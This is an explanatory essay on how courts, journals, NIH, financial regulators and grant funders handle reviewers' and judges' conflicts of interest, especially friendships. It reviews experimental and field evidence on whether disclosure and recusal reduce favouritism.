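Many journals have had no conflict-of-interest policy for reviewers. The University of Southern Denmark's *Conflicts of interest in peer review of biomedical research* cites a survey published in 2006, in which 42 of 91 medical journal editors (46%) reported having one. That survey is 20 years old and relied on the editors' own accounts. *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals* cites a 2013 study that checked the instructions of 399 biomedical journals and found that 90% required authors to disclose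 financial conflicts and 70% required non-financial ones, but only 39% required disclosures from editors. The gap between authors and reviewers remained in 2024, when researchers who wrote a letter in the medical journal JAMA observed that fewer journals extend their conflict policies to reviewers. Healio's *Most peer reviewers for major medical journals receive industry payments* (2024) reports their findings.

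Reviewers rarely declare conflicts of interest in published reviews. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process*, a 2023 survey, covered journals that publish their reviewers' reports. In a sample of 144 original studies, 70% of reviewers reported no conflict, 28% made no statement, and 2% declared one. In a second sample, of 115 randomised trials, 4% declared one. None of the editors named by the journals stated whether they had conflicts themselves. These figures understate how often conflicts arise, because a conscientious reviewer with a serious conflict would decline to review and so not be counted. Even so, 2% looks low for specialised fields in which authors and reviewers attend the same few conferences.

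Researchers know little about how undisclosed friendships affect reviews. In *Peer reviewers' conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, Korfitsen, Nejstgaard and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2022 and found 38 that set out to investigate reviewers' conflicts. Only four looked solely at non-financial interests. Thirty-three of the 38 were cross-sectional, capturing a single point in time, so it is hard to tell from them how a conflict affected a particular review. The University of Southern Denmark also cites a 2012 study in which a third of grant applicants reported personal experience of reviewers' non-financial conflicts. Disappointed applicants may suspect grudges too readily, but they are sometimes the only people who know about a real one.

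### Regulators' standing declarations

Staff at US financial regulators declare many of their interests before any case arrives. Those in sensitive posts file a confidential financial report when they start and again every year. They list their assets, income, debts and outside positions, and give financial details for a spouse and dependent children. An ethics official reviews the report, and the agency keeps it for six years. Managers can then avoid assigning staff to cases that involve their reported holdings.

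Employees do not list friends or flatmates on their financial disclosure reports. They have to raise a friendship when a particular matter comes up, so an ethics office may have a full list of an employee's shares without knowing whom that employee lives with. Outside reviewers for NIH choose between two statements about individual applications. Federal scientists who review for NIH make neither statement. According to NIH, they certify only that they comply with their own agency's rules on financial disclosure and conduct.

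A standing list of friends would be hard to justify at the SEC, where an investigator could be assigned to any of thousands of firms. It is more practical in AI safety, where the same organisations apply for money again and again. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators for a list that is close to this, though annual updates would probably be too infrequent.

### Disclosing a tie without describing it

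A statement about a relationship reveals information about two people, only one of whom took the job that requires disclosure. Institutions have found several ways to limit what these statements reveal.

One option is to disclose the category of the relationship without the name. The California Judges Association (2012) advised a judge who was dating a member of the Public Defender's Office. That person had not worked on the case and would not appear in it. The judge still had to disclose the relationship on the record, even though people generally knew about it, but could "merely state" that it was with a member of that office. The parties then know enough to decide whether to object, though in an office with four lawyers they can also more or less work out who the person is.

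Supreme Court justices can explain a recusal by citing a legal provision. In 2023 they issued a statement that allowed, but did not require, a "summary explanation" of a recusal, according to Fix the Court's *Alito Does Not Explain His Recusal One Week After Kagan Explained Hers* (2023). Justice Kagan then withdrew from a capital case, giving a citation and, in brackets, the words "prior government employment". According to Bloomberg Government's *Kagan Takes Small But Real Step Toward High Court Transparency*, justices routinely gave short explanations until they abandoned the practice at the end of the nineteenth century.

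Citing the judges' code works well for past jobs but badly for friendships, because the code has no provision on friends. A justice with a friend in the case could cite only the general clause on impartiality, from which readers would learn almost nothing. Citing the clause on relatives can reveal too much, since a reader with the list of lawyers could often work out which relative it was.

In September 2025, Justice Barrett defended not explaining recusals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Recusal Explanations Carry Potential Personal Costs* (2025), she worries that an explanation could identify another person and put them in a difficult position. She also mentioned the unsolicited pizzas strangers had sent to judges' homes, which judges take as a threat. Since she could not foresee what reasons might come up, she thought it "just better not to say". A uniform policy makes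 some sense, because a justice who explained every routine recusal would draw attention to the few unexplained ones.

But withholding a reason doesn't prevent speculation. Barrett gave no reason when she withdrew from a case about a religious charter school in Oklahoma, which ended in a 4–4 tie. Bloomberg Government cites a Bloomberg News report that she is close friends with an adviser to the school. A short explanation might have reduced the guesswork, but it would also have confirmed something about a private person.

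How much someone should disclose about a relationship depends on whether they withdraw from the decision. Someone who withdraws completely can reasonably keep the details private, because the relationship can no longer affect the decision. Reviewers using NIH's form, for example, withdraw from an application without stating why. Someone who wants to stay involved needs to reveal more, since nobody can judge whether "a personal relationship" is harmless without knowing what it is. Requiring the same detail from both groups discourages people who would otherwise step aside from doing so.

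Another option is to grade a tie without naming its kind. A judge in New York could tell the parties about a "close social relationship", the state committee's middle category, without mentioning details such as dinners or a wedding. A grantmaker could rate the tie from one to five and tell a colleague only the number. But nobody else can check the grade, and people may well rate their own friendships as less distorting than an outsider would. Giving a confidential account to the official who decides, and only the grade to everyone else, would solve much of this problem. Full public disclosure is harder to sustain, and Open Philanthropy ended its own in 2017.

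### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

These procedures assume that disclosure makes decisions fairer, or at least no worse. In several experiments it made them worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of jars of coins with advice from other students. The estimators saw the jars briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. The advisers got a better look and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

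On average, advisers suggested about $16.50 when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra $4, so disclosure left them worse off.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tests two proposed explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has been honest about the conflict feels entitled to be less honest in the advice. A grantmaker writing a report on a friend's project might exaggerate its merits because colleagues know about the friendship. If the grantmaker decides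 alone, there is no one to discount the advice, so only moral licensing could explain any extra favouritism.

Concern for reputation does not reliably solve the problem. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but gave their advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make bias worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But Sunita Sah, who has run many experiments on disclosure, found that it can reduce bias where advisers work under a strong norm of putting the client first. A doctor, for example, may see a disclosure form as a reminder of duty, while a salesperson may see it as a formality that frees them to make the pitch.

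All of these experiments used money to create the conflict. The best evidence on friendship comes from Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*. They asked 56 corporate directors to imagine sitting on the board of a biotech company. The company was on course to earn about $800 million, and its chief executive would receive a bonus of 30% of base pay if earnings reached $810 million. The only way to reach that target was to cut the $40 million research budget. Every million dollars cut added one percentage point to the risk of losing ground to competitors.

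The researchers told about two thirds of the directors that they were social friends of the chief executive. They told half of these friends that they had disclosed the friendship to the board, management and shareholders, and the other half that they had not. The results appear in Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial*:

| What the researchers told the directors | Average cut to research | Directors willing to cut $10 million or more |
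|---|---|---|
| No friendship with the chief executive | $3.53 million | 6% |
| An undisclosed friendship | $5.83 million | 28% |
| A disclosed friendship | $9.71 million | 62% |

A cut of $10 million was enough to trigger the bonus. Friendship alone raised the average cut by $2.3 million, and disclosing the friendship raised it by another $3.9 million. According to the Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014), the researchers' explanation was that disclosure gave directors a moral licence to reward their friend.

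The result is striking, but the groups were small. The percentages fit 13 of 21 directors in the disclosed group and 5 of 18 in the undisclosed group, so the difference comes down to about seven people. The friendship was also imaginary. A director who has known the chief executive for 20 years might feel more loyalty than the experiment produced, or more embarrassment about showing it. The awkwardness of actually disclosing a friendship, which participants only imagined doing, might also make directors more careful. On the other hand, the participants were working directors rather than students, and they faced the kind of decision boards really make.

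### What disclosure does to the audience

Estimators in the coin experiments corrected poorly for a conflict even when they knew exactly what it was. Journal reviewers did no better in a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. The researchers showed the authors' conflict disclosures to some reviewers and withheld them from others. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reported that the disclosures had no effect on reviewers' recommendations, even when authors declared conflicts. They also had no effect on seven other measures of the manuscripts' quality. The reviewers may have thought the declared interests harmless, or they may not have known what to do with them. It is hard to judge how much a consulting fee should lower one's opinion of a trial, and even harder to judge how much a friendship should.

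Disclosure can also make people less willing to refuse advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe how people who hear about an adviser's conflict may trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because turning it down would now imply that the adviser is corrupt. In some of this group's experiments, participants chose between two lotteries after an adviser who stood to gain had recommended the plainly worse one. The pressure to comply eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when participants could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

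Those experiments concerned money too, but the embarrassment is likely to be worse with friendship. Suppose a grantmaker tells colleagues, "She's a close friend, but I honestly think this is the best proposal we've had." Anyone who disagrees is casting doubt on both a colleague's honesty and the friend's work. The experiments suggest some easy precautions. An administrator, rather than the grantmaker, can announce the tie, and colleagues can write down their scores before anyone speaks. Courts do something similar when they let the parties discuss a waiver without the judge.

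Disclosure may even make people view the discloser more favourably. In a second experiment by Rose and colleagues, shareholders who knew about the friendship were more likely to agree with directors' decisions to cut research. Disclosure should have the opposite effect, but the directors who favoured their friend most also received the most approval.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the conflicting laboratory results. They acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or norms reduced the harm, but argue that disclosure works best in studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. People can correct for a deliberate lie once they know about it. Favouritism towards a friend is probably less deliberate. After a year of hearing about a friend's proposal over dinner, a reviewer may sincerely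 find it clearer than a stranger's, and neither the reviewer nor the audience can tell how much of that clarity came from those conversations.

### What disclosure does to the choice to take on a conflict

The most hopeful results concern people who can still avoid the conflict. Sah and George Loewenstein ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could turn down the pay that would bias them. More advisers turned it down when they had to disclose their incentives, so that they could report having no conflict. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect. The researchers think people dislike looking biased and will give up some money to avoid it.

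This finding is also about money, and it applies only partly to friendship. An adviser can refuse a commission, but it would be absurd for a grantmaker to drop a friend who might apply for funding. The grantmaker can, however, decline to handle the friend's application. That is easiest if the disclosure form arrives before anyone has assigned the files, when a colleague can take over with little extra work. Once the grantmaker has spent three weeks on the file and written half a recommendation, disclosing the friendship and carrying on will be much more tempting than handing it over.

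## Who decides whether a person must step aside

After a relationship is disclosed, someone must decide whether it is serious enough to keep the person out of a decision. In US courts, the judge who has the relationship usually decides. In other institutions, the organiser of the review or an ethics official does, and sometimes the people affected can decide.

| Who decides | What they know | What they ask | How others can challenge the ruling |
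|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Everything about the relationship | Whether a reasonable, informed outsider would doubt the judge's impartiality | By appeal, which rarely succeeds |
| The organiser of a review | What reviewers declare, and what people in the field know | Whether the tie is likely to bias the review or would look that way to a reasonable person | With difficulty, since applicants seldom learn enough to object |
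| An ethics official | What the employee or a supervisor reports | Whether a reasonable person would doubt the employee's impartiality and, if so, whether the agency needs the employee anyway | Supervisors can ask for a ruling, but the rule gives outsiders no such right |
| The parties to a case | What the judge discloses | Anything they like | Any party can refuse |

### Judges who rule on their own recusal

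A litigant who thinks a federal judge should withdraw files a motion, and the same judge normally rules on it. In 1911, Congress tried to take this decision away from trial judges. Under 28 U.S.C. 144, a party can swear a statement that the judge is personally biased, and if the statement is timely and sufficient, another judge must take over. Such removals are rare, according to *Federal Judicial Disqualification* (Buhai, 2011). The party must normally file at least ten days before the court's term begins and must give facts that point to actual bias. Few judges reveal such facts, and a friendship alone would hardly be enough.

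A minority of states have a different judge rule on a recusal motion. In others, the challenged judge checks only whether the motion is legally sufficient, and another judge decides whether to grant it.

Appeal courts seldom reverse a judge's refusal to withdraw. Buhai counted 1,080 federal appeals against such refusals between 1980 and 2007. The courts reversed 8.1% of the refusals and sent another 3.7% back for further proceedings. They reversed 16.2% when the complaint concerned a personal relationship with a lawyer and 9.4% when it concerned one with a party, but these percentages represent only about six and five reversals, so the gap means little. The differences between regions are harder to dismiss, since one appeal court reversed 20.8% of refusals and another only 1.9%.

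For comparison, plaintiffs who appealed civil judgments of all kinds won a reversal about 12% of the time, and defendants about 33%. Appeal judges may be deferring to trial judges on recusal. But lawyers may also add a weak recusal complaint to an appeal they were already bringing, and judges who withdraw in the clearest cases leave nothing to appeal. Buhai had no count of the motions that judges granted or that nobody appealed, so these figures don't measure how often recusal motions succeed.

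Judges may also ignore a conflict that someone has pointed out to them. *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments* (Thorley, 2019) describes a field experiment on Wisconsin judges, who run for election and take donations from lawyers. The experiment covered 60 new civil cases in which a lawyer had given at least $200 to the judge's campaign. In 28 of them, chosen at random, an outside group sent the judge a letter that named the donation and asked the judge to withdraw.

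The letters had no significant effect on recusal. In 242 similar cases without a letter, judges withdrew about 6% of the time and never disclosed the donation. Judges who got a letter disclosed it in 32% of cases, but the other lawyers were no more likely to ask for recusal. Lawyers have reasons to keep quiet. According to a saying among Texas attorneys, anyone who points a recusal motion at a judge should make sure "it is loaded with a silver bullet". Thorley suggests that judges dislike withdrawing because it means admitting a conflict, takes time and can look like shirking.

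The donations were modest, none above $1,000, and Wisconsin does not require judges to withdraw over a lawful contribution alone. Judges might take a close friendship more seriously. In one of the two recusals in the experiment's control group, the judge cited a close relationship with the parties, not the donation.

### The Supreme Court's code

The Supreme Court adopted its first written ethics code in November 2023. Like the standard for other federal judges, the code's test for disqualification depends on how a justice's participation would appear to an outsider, and it specifies that the outsider must be unbiased. The code also presumes that justices are impartial and requires them to sit unless a ground for disqualification applies. Lazarus (2026), in *Lessons from the States for Promoting Procedural Regularity*, objects that it contains no procedure for applying this test to a case.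 Each justice still decides alone, and no higher court can review the decision.

In April 2023 all nine justices signed a statement defending their practice of deciding their own recusals, arguing that if colleagues could review these decisions, the Court could affect the outcome of a case by choosing who took part. Also, nobody replaces an absent justice, and the side that wants to overturn a ruling still needs five votes, so an absence hurts it as much as a vote against it. In July 2024 Justice Kagan suggested that respected lower-court judges could review recusal decisions, which would at least avoid having justices remove one another. Justice Jackson later supported the idea.

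So far the Court has improved only the search for conflicts. Howe's *Supreme Court updates recusals process* reports that in February 2026 the Court announced software that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with lists from each justice's chambers. Since 16 March, litigants have also had to list everyone involved in the proceedings, along with stock ticker symbols. These changes should help catch oversights about shares, such as the one in January, when Justice Alito withdrew from a case less than a week before the hearing because a company in which he owned stock was still part of the litigation in the lower court. The software could also flag a friend, but only if the chambers had listed that friend, and the justice would still decide what to do about it.

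Some states have tried the review by colleagues that the justices fear. Lazarus surveyed the highest courts of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and justices from 42 of them replied. Most of these courts leave recusal to the individual justice, but ten states let someone else overrule a justice who refuses to withdraw. In Texas, the rest of the court votes on the motion. A Vermont justice may grant a motion or refer it to the full court, but may not deny it alone. Minnesota picks three acting justices at random to decide.

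None of the ten has ever overruled a justice, and the reason is unclear. Justices may withdraw in every serious case because they don't want colleagues to correct them in public, or the colleagues may be reluctant to set a precedent that someone could use against them later. Still, the record is evidence against the fear that justices would use review to remove opponents from cases. Reviewing a colleague has sometimes caused bitterness, but so has the lack of review. One state justice told Lazarus about a colleague who kept sitting on cases involving his own father, a senior official. This drew heavy public criticism, followed by flimsy demands that another judge withdraw, apparently in retaliation.

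### Whether people can judge their own bias

Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. If judges have this blind spot, even honest ones are poorly placed to decide whether their own friendships require them to step aside.

Research on judges' confidence in their own work gives some support to this worry. In a study that Buhai describes, judges anonymously estimated how often appeal courts would reverse them compared with other judges. More than half, 56.1%, placed themselves in the quarter with the fewest reversals, though at most 25% could have been right. The judges had nothing to gain from boasting, so many of them probably believed their estimates. But the question was about legal skill, and a judge who overrates their own skill can still recognise that a case involving a best friend is a conflict of interest.

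Another experiment bears on how well people can imagine an outsider's view, because knowing the outcome changed what participants thought had been foreseeable. They decided whether someone had been negligent for not taking precautions against a flood. The researchers told them to find negligence only if the chance of a flood had been above 10% a year. Everyone read the same information about that chance, but some also learned that a flood had happened. Of those, 57% found negligence, compared with 24% of the others.

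Buhai thinks something similar happened to Justice Antonin Scalia in 2004. Three weeks after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case brought to it by Vice President Dick Cheney, Scalia flew with Cheney, an old friend, on a government plane to hunt ducks in Louisiana. The Sierra Club, an environmental group on the other side of the case, asked Scalia to withdraw. He refused, saying that he had never been alone with Cheney during the hunt and that it was unreasonable to think a justice could be "bought so cheap".

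Scalia knew what he and the litigant had and hadn't discussed, but an outsider who knew only that they had gone on holiday together might reasonably have wondered about it. Buhai's account of Scalia's thinking is a guess, but it exposes a weakness in the appearance standard. The imaginary outsider is supposed to know the relevant facts, and sometimes only the judge can vouch for them. A judge who trusts their own account will naturally assume that the outsider would trust it too.

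### The case for letting people decide for themselves

One reason to let people decide for themselves whether to step aside is that they know most about their own relationships. A colleague can't easily tell whether a judge and a lawyer who dine together once a year are close, and finding out could mean asking intrusive questions about a marriage or an affair. A judge who decides alone can withdraw without telling anyone why. Letting judges decide also gives some protection against tactical challenges, because litigants have a motive to remove a judge they expect to rule against them, and the loudest critics of a justice often want a particular result.

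Bam (2015), in *Recusal Failure*, calls it "foolhardy" to let those most likely to be biased decide on recusal. Judges know more about their own relationships, which is a good reason to make them supply the facts. It doesn't justify letting them apply the test, because they have no special insight into how a friendship looks from outside. Privacy is a stronger argument for letting judges decide, but a judge who wants to withdraw could still do so without explanation, and one who wants to stay could explain the relationship in confidence to a single reviewer.

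A neutral reviewer can reject a recusal motion filed for tactical reasons as easily as the judge can, and with more credibility. Lazarus observes that justices tend to dismiss complaints on the ground that the person complaining is biased, without considering whether someone with no stake in the result might have the same doubt. The Brennan Center wants neutral judges to review recusal motions and courts to give reasons for their decisions. Written reasons would also help later judges, who otherwise have few examples to follow.

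A milder option for institutions that want to keep self-judgement is to reward people for seeking advice first. New York judges can ask the state ethics committee discussed earlier for written advice. If they follow it, they are safe from discipline even if the conduct commission later disagrees. The committee publishes its advice, and other judges who follow it get the same protection. This gives judges a selfish reason to consult someone less involved.

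### The organiser of the review

At NIH, the scientific review officer who runs a panel also rules on its members' conflicts. The officer reads the reviewers' declarations and may know the field well enough to recognise an undeclared friendship. Under the regulation, a conflict is real if either the officer finds one or the reviewer admits to one. Self-judgement is much safer under this rule, because the officer can still remove a reviewer who is too confident of being fair.

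Organisers have an interest of their own, since they need enough experts to fill the panel. NIH's policy on contract proposals deals with this by having the review officer apply the rules but letting only the Deputy Director for Extramural Research waive them. The Deputy Director may not delegate that power. Federal scientists on the panel need permission from their own agencies instead, so two reviewers with the same tie to the same company could get different answers. The company could do little about either decision, because NIH would not tell it about the tie.

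Journal editors decide whether a reviewer must step aside, but often nobody makes that decision about the editors. Under ICMJE's guidance, editors should withdraw from decisions about manuscripts on which they have a conflict, which leaves them to notice the conflict themselves. A colleague can then take over. If the editor-in-chief has the conflict, an outside guest editor would be a better choice, because a deputy may hesitate to reject a paper by the boss's friend. It is hard for authors to object, since few editors publish their own conflicts and a complaint may well go to the editor it concerns.

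### The ethics official

Staff at US financial regulators first consider their own conflicts, as judges do, but an official designated by the agency can overrule them. For example, a bank examiner would first consider whether she had a conflict if she were due to inspect a bank where her housemate works in the lending department and earns a bonus that depends on profits.

The list of covered relationships includes the employer of the examiner's spouse, parent or child, but not her housemate's employer, so it doesn't cover the bank. The Office of Government Ethics provides three other grounds for applying the rule. It applies if the inspection is likely to have a direct and predictable effect on the housemate's finances, or if the housemate represents the bank in dealings with the regulator. If neither is true, the examiner can use the general provision for any other circumstance that might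 raise doubts.

The official first decides whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would be likely to question the examiner's impartiality. The examiner can raise the matter, her supervisor can ask for a ruling, or the official can act unprompted, even after she has withdrawn. If the official decides that a reasonable person would not be likely to question her impartiality, he or she may tell her to continue. In one of the Office's examples, a Defense Department employee tests aircraft electronics made by a company that has just hired the employee's adult child to work in human resources. The employee may reasonably continue, because the child's work is unrelated to the electronics. The same reasoning might allow the examiner to continue if her housemate worked in the bank's canteen.

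A housemate in lending is harder to dismiss. If the official thinks a reasonable person would have doubts, the next question is whether the government's interest in using this examiner outweighs them. The rule lists six factors that the official may consider:

- The nature of the relationship. Housemates who barely speak raise less doubt than friends who have lived together for ten years.
- The effect on the other person's finances. A bad report might wipe out the housemate's bonus, whereas a fixed salary would probably survive it.
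- The employee's role, and how much discretion it involves. Checking whether the bank filed its forms on time leaves little room for favouritism. Judging whether its loans are sound leaves a lot.
- The sensitivity of the matter. A routine inspection is less sensitive than an investigation into suspected fraud.
- The difficulty of giving the work to someone else. In an office with 30 examiners, this counts for almost nothing.
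- Changes to the employee's duties that would reduce the doubt. She could inspect the bank's computer security while a colleague takes the loans.

Here the official should probably keep her away from the loans at least, and off the whole inspection if a colleague is free to do it. The rule does not weight the factors, so two officials could reasonably disagree. A note from the Office of Government Ethics makes clear that a supervisor may give the work to someone else because of how it would look, even where the rule doesn't apply.

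If the official authorises the examiner to take part, she can no longer cite the same appearance problem as a reason to withdraw. This rule stops employees from dropping a difficult case halfway through, but it applies only while the circumstances stay the same. If the housemates became a couple, she could raise the matter again.

The procedure's main weakness is that the official need not put an authorisation in writing unless someone asks. An outsider who later learned about the housemate might find no record of why the agency let the examiner continue. The official also works for the agency that wants the inspection finished. Still, an official who has never met the housemate is likely to see the friendship more clearly than the examiner does. A private funder can also copy the arrangement easily, as Open Philanthropy did when it involved its legal team.

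### The parties themselves

Lawyers call it remittal when the parties agree to keep a judge who would otherwise have to withdraw. Under Rule 2.11 of the Maine Code of Judicial Conduct, which follows the ABA's Rule 2.11(C), the judge explains the conflict on the record, and the parties and their lawyers must then agree in private, as in federal court, to waive it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adds that the discussion must be free from coercion, "express or implied". In Wisconsin the judge must also be willing to continue, so an uncomfortable judge can withdraw even if everyone else agrees to the waiver.

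The parties can keep a judge without applying any test or giving reasons. They may trust her, or they may not want to wait months for another. They can't waive a judge's personal bias, presumably because it damages confidence in the courts as well as their own case. The parties depend on the judge for information, so a court has held that their consent requires actual knowledge of the tie.

It is hard to tell whether consent is genuine even when everyone knows the facts. Lazarus and Chief Justice Roberts have been friends since their first year of law school and were roommates for several years afterwards. Lazarus has argued several cases before the Roberts Court, and each time he disclosed the friendship in writing to all the other lawyers. None of them asked the Chief Justice to withdraw. Lazarus thinks they were right, and perhaps they agreed. But a lawyer who had doubts would also have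 had to weigh the risk of annoying the Chief Justice just before asking for his vote.

Waiver suits a lawsuit because the court knows who the parties are and can ask each of them for consent. In a grant round, a hundred applicants may compete for the same money. If one of them is the grantmaker's friend, that applicant would readily waive the conflict, but the other ninety-nine have reason to object and usually don't know about the friendship.

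## What a recused person may still do, and whether favouritism survives

Recusal can mean anything from not voting on a case to having no contact with it. The difference matters because researchers in Sweden and Canada have found that grant applicants with a connection to a panel member score higher even when that member takes no part in scoring them.

### From abstaining to moving the case

The table runs from the weakest form of recusal to the strongest.

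| What the person gives up | What they can still do | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Read the file, argue for a friend and see how colleagues lean | Some journals, since ICMJE asks editors to withdraw from the decision and leaves the details to each journal |
| The vote and the score | Join the discussion, unless another rule prevents it | The Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995 |
| A place in the room | Score rival applications | The Canadian Institutes of Health Research |
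| The room and the file | Score rival applications | NIH, for most conflicts over grants |
| All contact with the case and the colleagues handling it, known as screening | Work on other cases in the same office | Financial regulators, when they reassign a case internally |
| The whole panel's or judge's role in the case | Nothing in that case | Federal trial courts, and NIH when a panel member applies for a grant |

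A recused member who gives up only their vote keeps most of their influence. On a panel of 12, one vote rarely changes the result, but ten minutes of praise from the person who knows the applicant best easily could.

NIH has two levels of recusal for grant reviewers. Reviewers stay out of the whole meeting if they have a major role in one of the applications or would gain money directly from it. Those with lesser conflicts, such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper, leave the room only for the affected application and may not open its file. Neither list mentions friendship, so the review officer would presumably ask an applicant's friend to leave the room for that application rather than miss the whole meeting.

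A reviewer who leaves the room for a friend's application can still score the applications competing with it. Spotila (2017) raised this problem in *NIH's management of conflict of interest*, published on a patient advocacy group's website. Several of the 26 members of the NIH panel in question had published or worked with applicants. Spotila asked what would stop a reviewer from "tanking competitors' applications". Richard Nakamura, who then ran NIH's Center for Scientific Review, pointed to the training that review officers and panel chairs receive.

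On a panel that size, a reviewer who marks a rival a full point too harshly moves the average by only about 0.04. One reviewer has more influence on a smaller panel. The Canadian funder, whose panels had 10 to 15 members, limited that influence by requiring every member's score to fall within half a point of a consensus between the two main reviewers.

HHS is stricter about contracts. A reviewer with a conflict over one proposal generally may not review any proposal that answers the same request. NIH can waive this if no other qualified reviewer has the same essential expertise, but the reviewer still may not review the proposal that caused the conflict. The same rule would make sense for any grant round in which a few applicants compete directly for the same money.

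NIH uses the strongest form of recusal, moving an application to a different panel, only for its panel members' own applications. The new panel may be another standing one or a temporary one labelled "Member Conflict". These temporary panels are still in regular use. The Federal Register (2026) lists four due to meet on 30 April alone, on dermatology, pain, HIV and epidemiology.

Whether one member's conflict should disqualify the whole panel is partly a matter of judgement. NIH used to treat an entire panel as conflicted if an application named one of its members as a consultant. NIH's *Peer Review Notes* (2000) explained that large collaborations had become so common that the most suitable experts were often the ones with conflicts. NIH therefore changed the rule so that only the consultant had to leave the room. The whole panel was still in conflict if a member's part in the project was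 "substantial", and the official running the panel decided what counted as substantial.

Panel members had long suspected that review by a different panel put them at a disadvantage. NIH found that they won grants relatively often, and that their scores did not differ substantially between their time on the panel and afterwards. The high success rate means little, because NIH picks strong scientists for its panels. The comparison over time is more useful, because members' applications could presumably go back to their former colleagues once they had left, and favouritism should then have raised their scores. The lack of a substantial change is mild evidence against favouritism at NIH, though the finding is 26 years old and the newsletter gives no figures.

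### The Swedish fellowships

Researchers can rarely test whether recusal works, because funders keep individual scores secret. The Swedish Medical Research Council also kept its scores secret until two scientists at Göteborg University appealed and a court ruled in 1995 that they were official documents. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) used these scores to study all 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995.

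Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores to get a number between 0 and 64, and ranked applicants by the average of the five results.

Wennerås and Wold concentrated on the competence score. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their factors included the applicant's publications, sex, nationality, education, field and university, and any affiliation with a committee member. They measured publications in six ways, three of which gave statistically significant models. The best of these used "impact points", which add up the impact factors of the journals that published the applicant's papers. A paper in *Nature* earned about 25 points. Leaving aside differences between committees,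 the model comes to roughly this:

competence score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 for a man + 0.22 for an affiliation with a committee member + 0.10 for a letter of recommendation

The average applicant had 40 impact points. With that record and no letter, a woman without an affiliation would get a competence score of about 2.22, and a woman with one would get 2.44. To catch up, the unaffiliated woman would need another 67 impact points (0.22 divided by 0.0033), or about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 29 to 105 impact points, so the size of the bonus is quite uncertain. The bonus was 0.22 in the best model, and 0.20 and 0.23 in the other two significant models.

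The council noted these affiliations on its evaluation forms and did not allow the affiliated member to score the applicant. The bonus therefore came from the other reviewers. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these supposedly neutral colleagues had compensated by raising their own scores. But the rule they describe covers only scoring, so the affiliated member may have stayed for the discussion. If so, their result is evidence against a weak form of recusal and is less informative about stronger forms.

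The estimate also depends on only about 14 people, because just 12% of the women and 13% of the men in the sample of 114 had an affiliation. Wennerås and Wold call the effect a "friendship bonus", but they did not separate friends from former supervisors or colleagues.

In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the test on newer applications to Sweden's medical research funder. There were 280 applications, according to Hu and Huang's *Connections and Scientific Grants* (2022). Sandström and Hällsten adjusted the scores for differences between committees and the publication records for differences between fields, then ran a regression much like the original one. Applicants affiliated with a reviewer received a bonus of about 15% on their scores. That was enough to lift an applicant with otherwise average scores into the group that won grants,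 according to *Does cronyism affect grant application success?* (Mom, Sandström and van den Besselaar, 2018).

In the later study, women scored about 10% higher than comparable men, reversing the earlier result on gender. The affiliation bonus appeared again, so it is less likely to have been a quirk of the 14 affiliated applicants in 1995. But both studies cover medical research in one small country and use publication records as a proxy for an applicant's quality.

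### Results from other funders

The largest test of recusal comes from Canada, where panel members with a declared conflict missed both the discussion and the scoring. Researchers analysed 11,624 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research between 2012 and 2014. After adjusting for the applicant's past record, they found that applications scored 0.09 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4.9, if at least one panel member had a conflict. Even this small difference could affect who got funded, because less than 0.1 points often separated successful applications from unsuccessful ones.

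The Canadian data recorded that a conflict existed but not what kind. Two thirds of applications had at least one conflicted panel member, so many of the conflicts were probably as remote as a shared employer. If close friendships produced a much larger bonus, the average would not show it.

Most studies of other funders have data only on where people work. Mom and colleagues looked at 2,916 applicants for starting grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research. Of those who planned to work at a panellist's institution, 15.5% won one, compared with 11.2% of those with no such link. The gap was widest in the life sciences, at 24.2% to 12.7%, and there was no advantage in the physical sciences and engineering. The researchers assumed that panellists left the room when the panel discussed applications involving their own institution, but did not check.

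British data also show no advantage in those fields. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* (Banal-Estañol, 2023) uses applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council from 2000 to 2007. In an earlier version of the analysis, applicants who shared a university with panel members were no more likely to succeed than others. This may be because favouritism is easier where scientists agree less about what good work is, an explanation Mom and colleagues suggest for the ERC.

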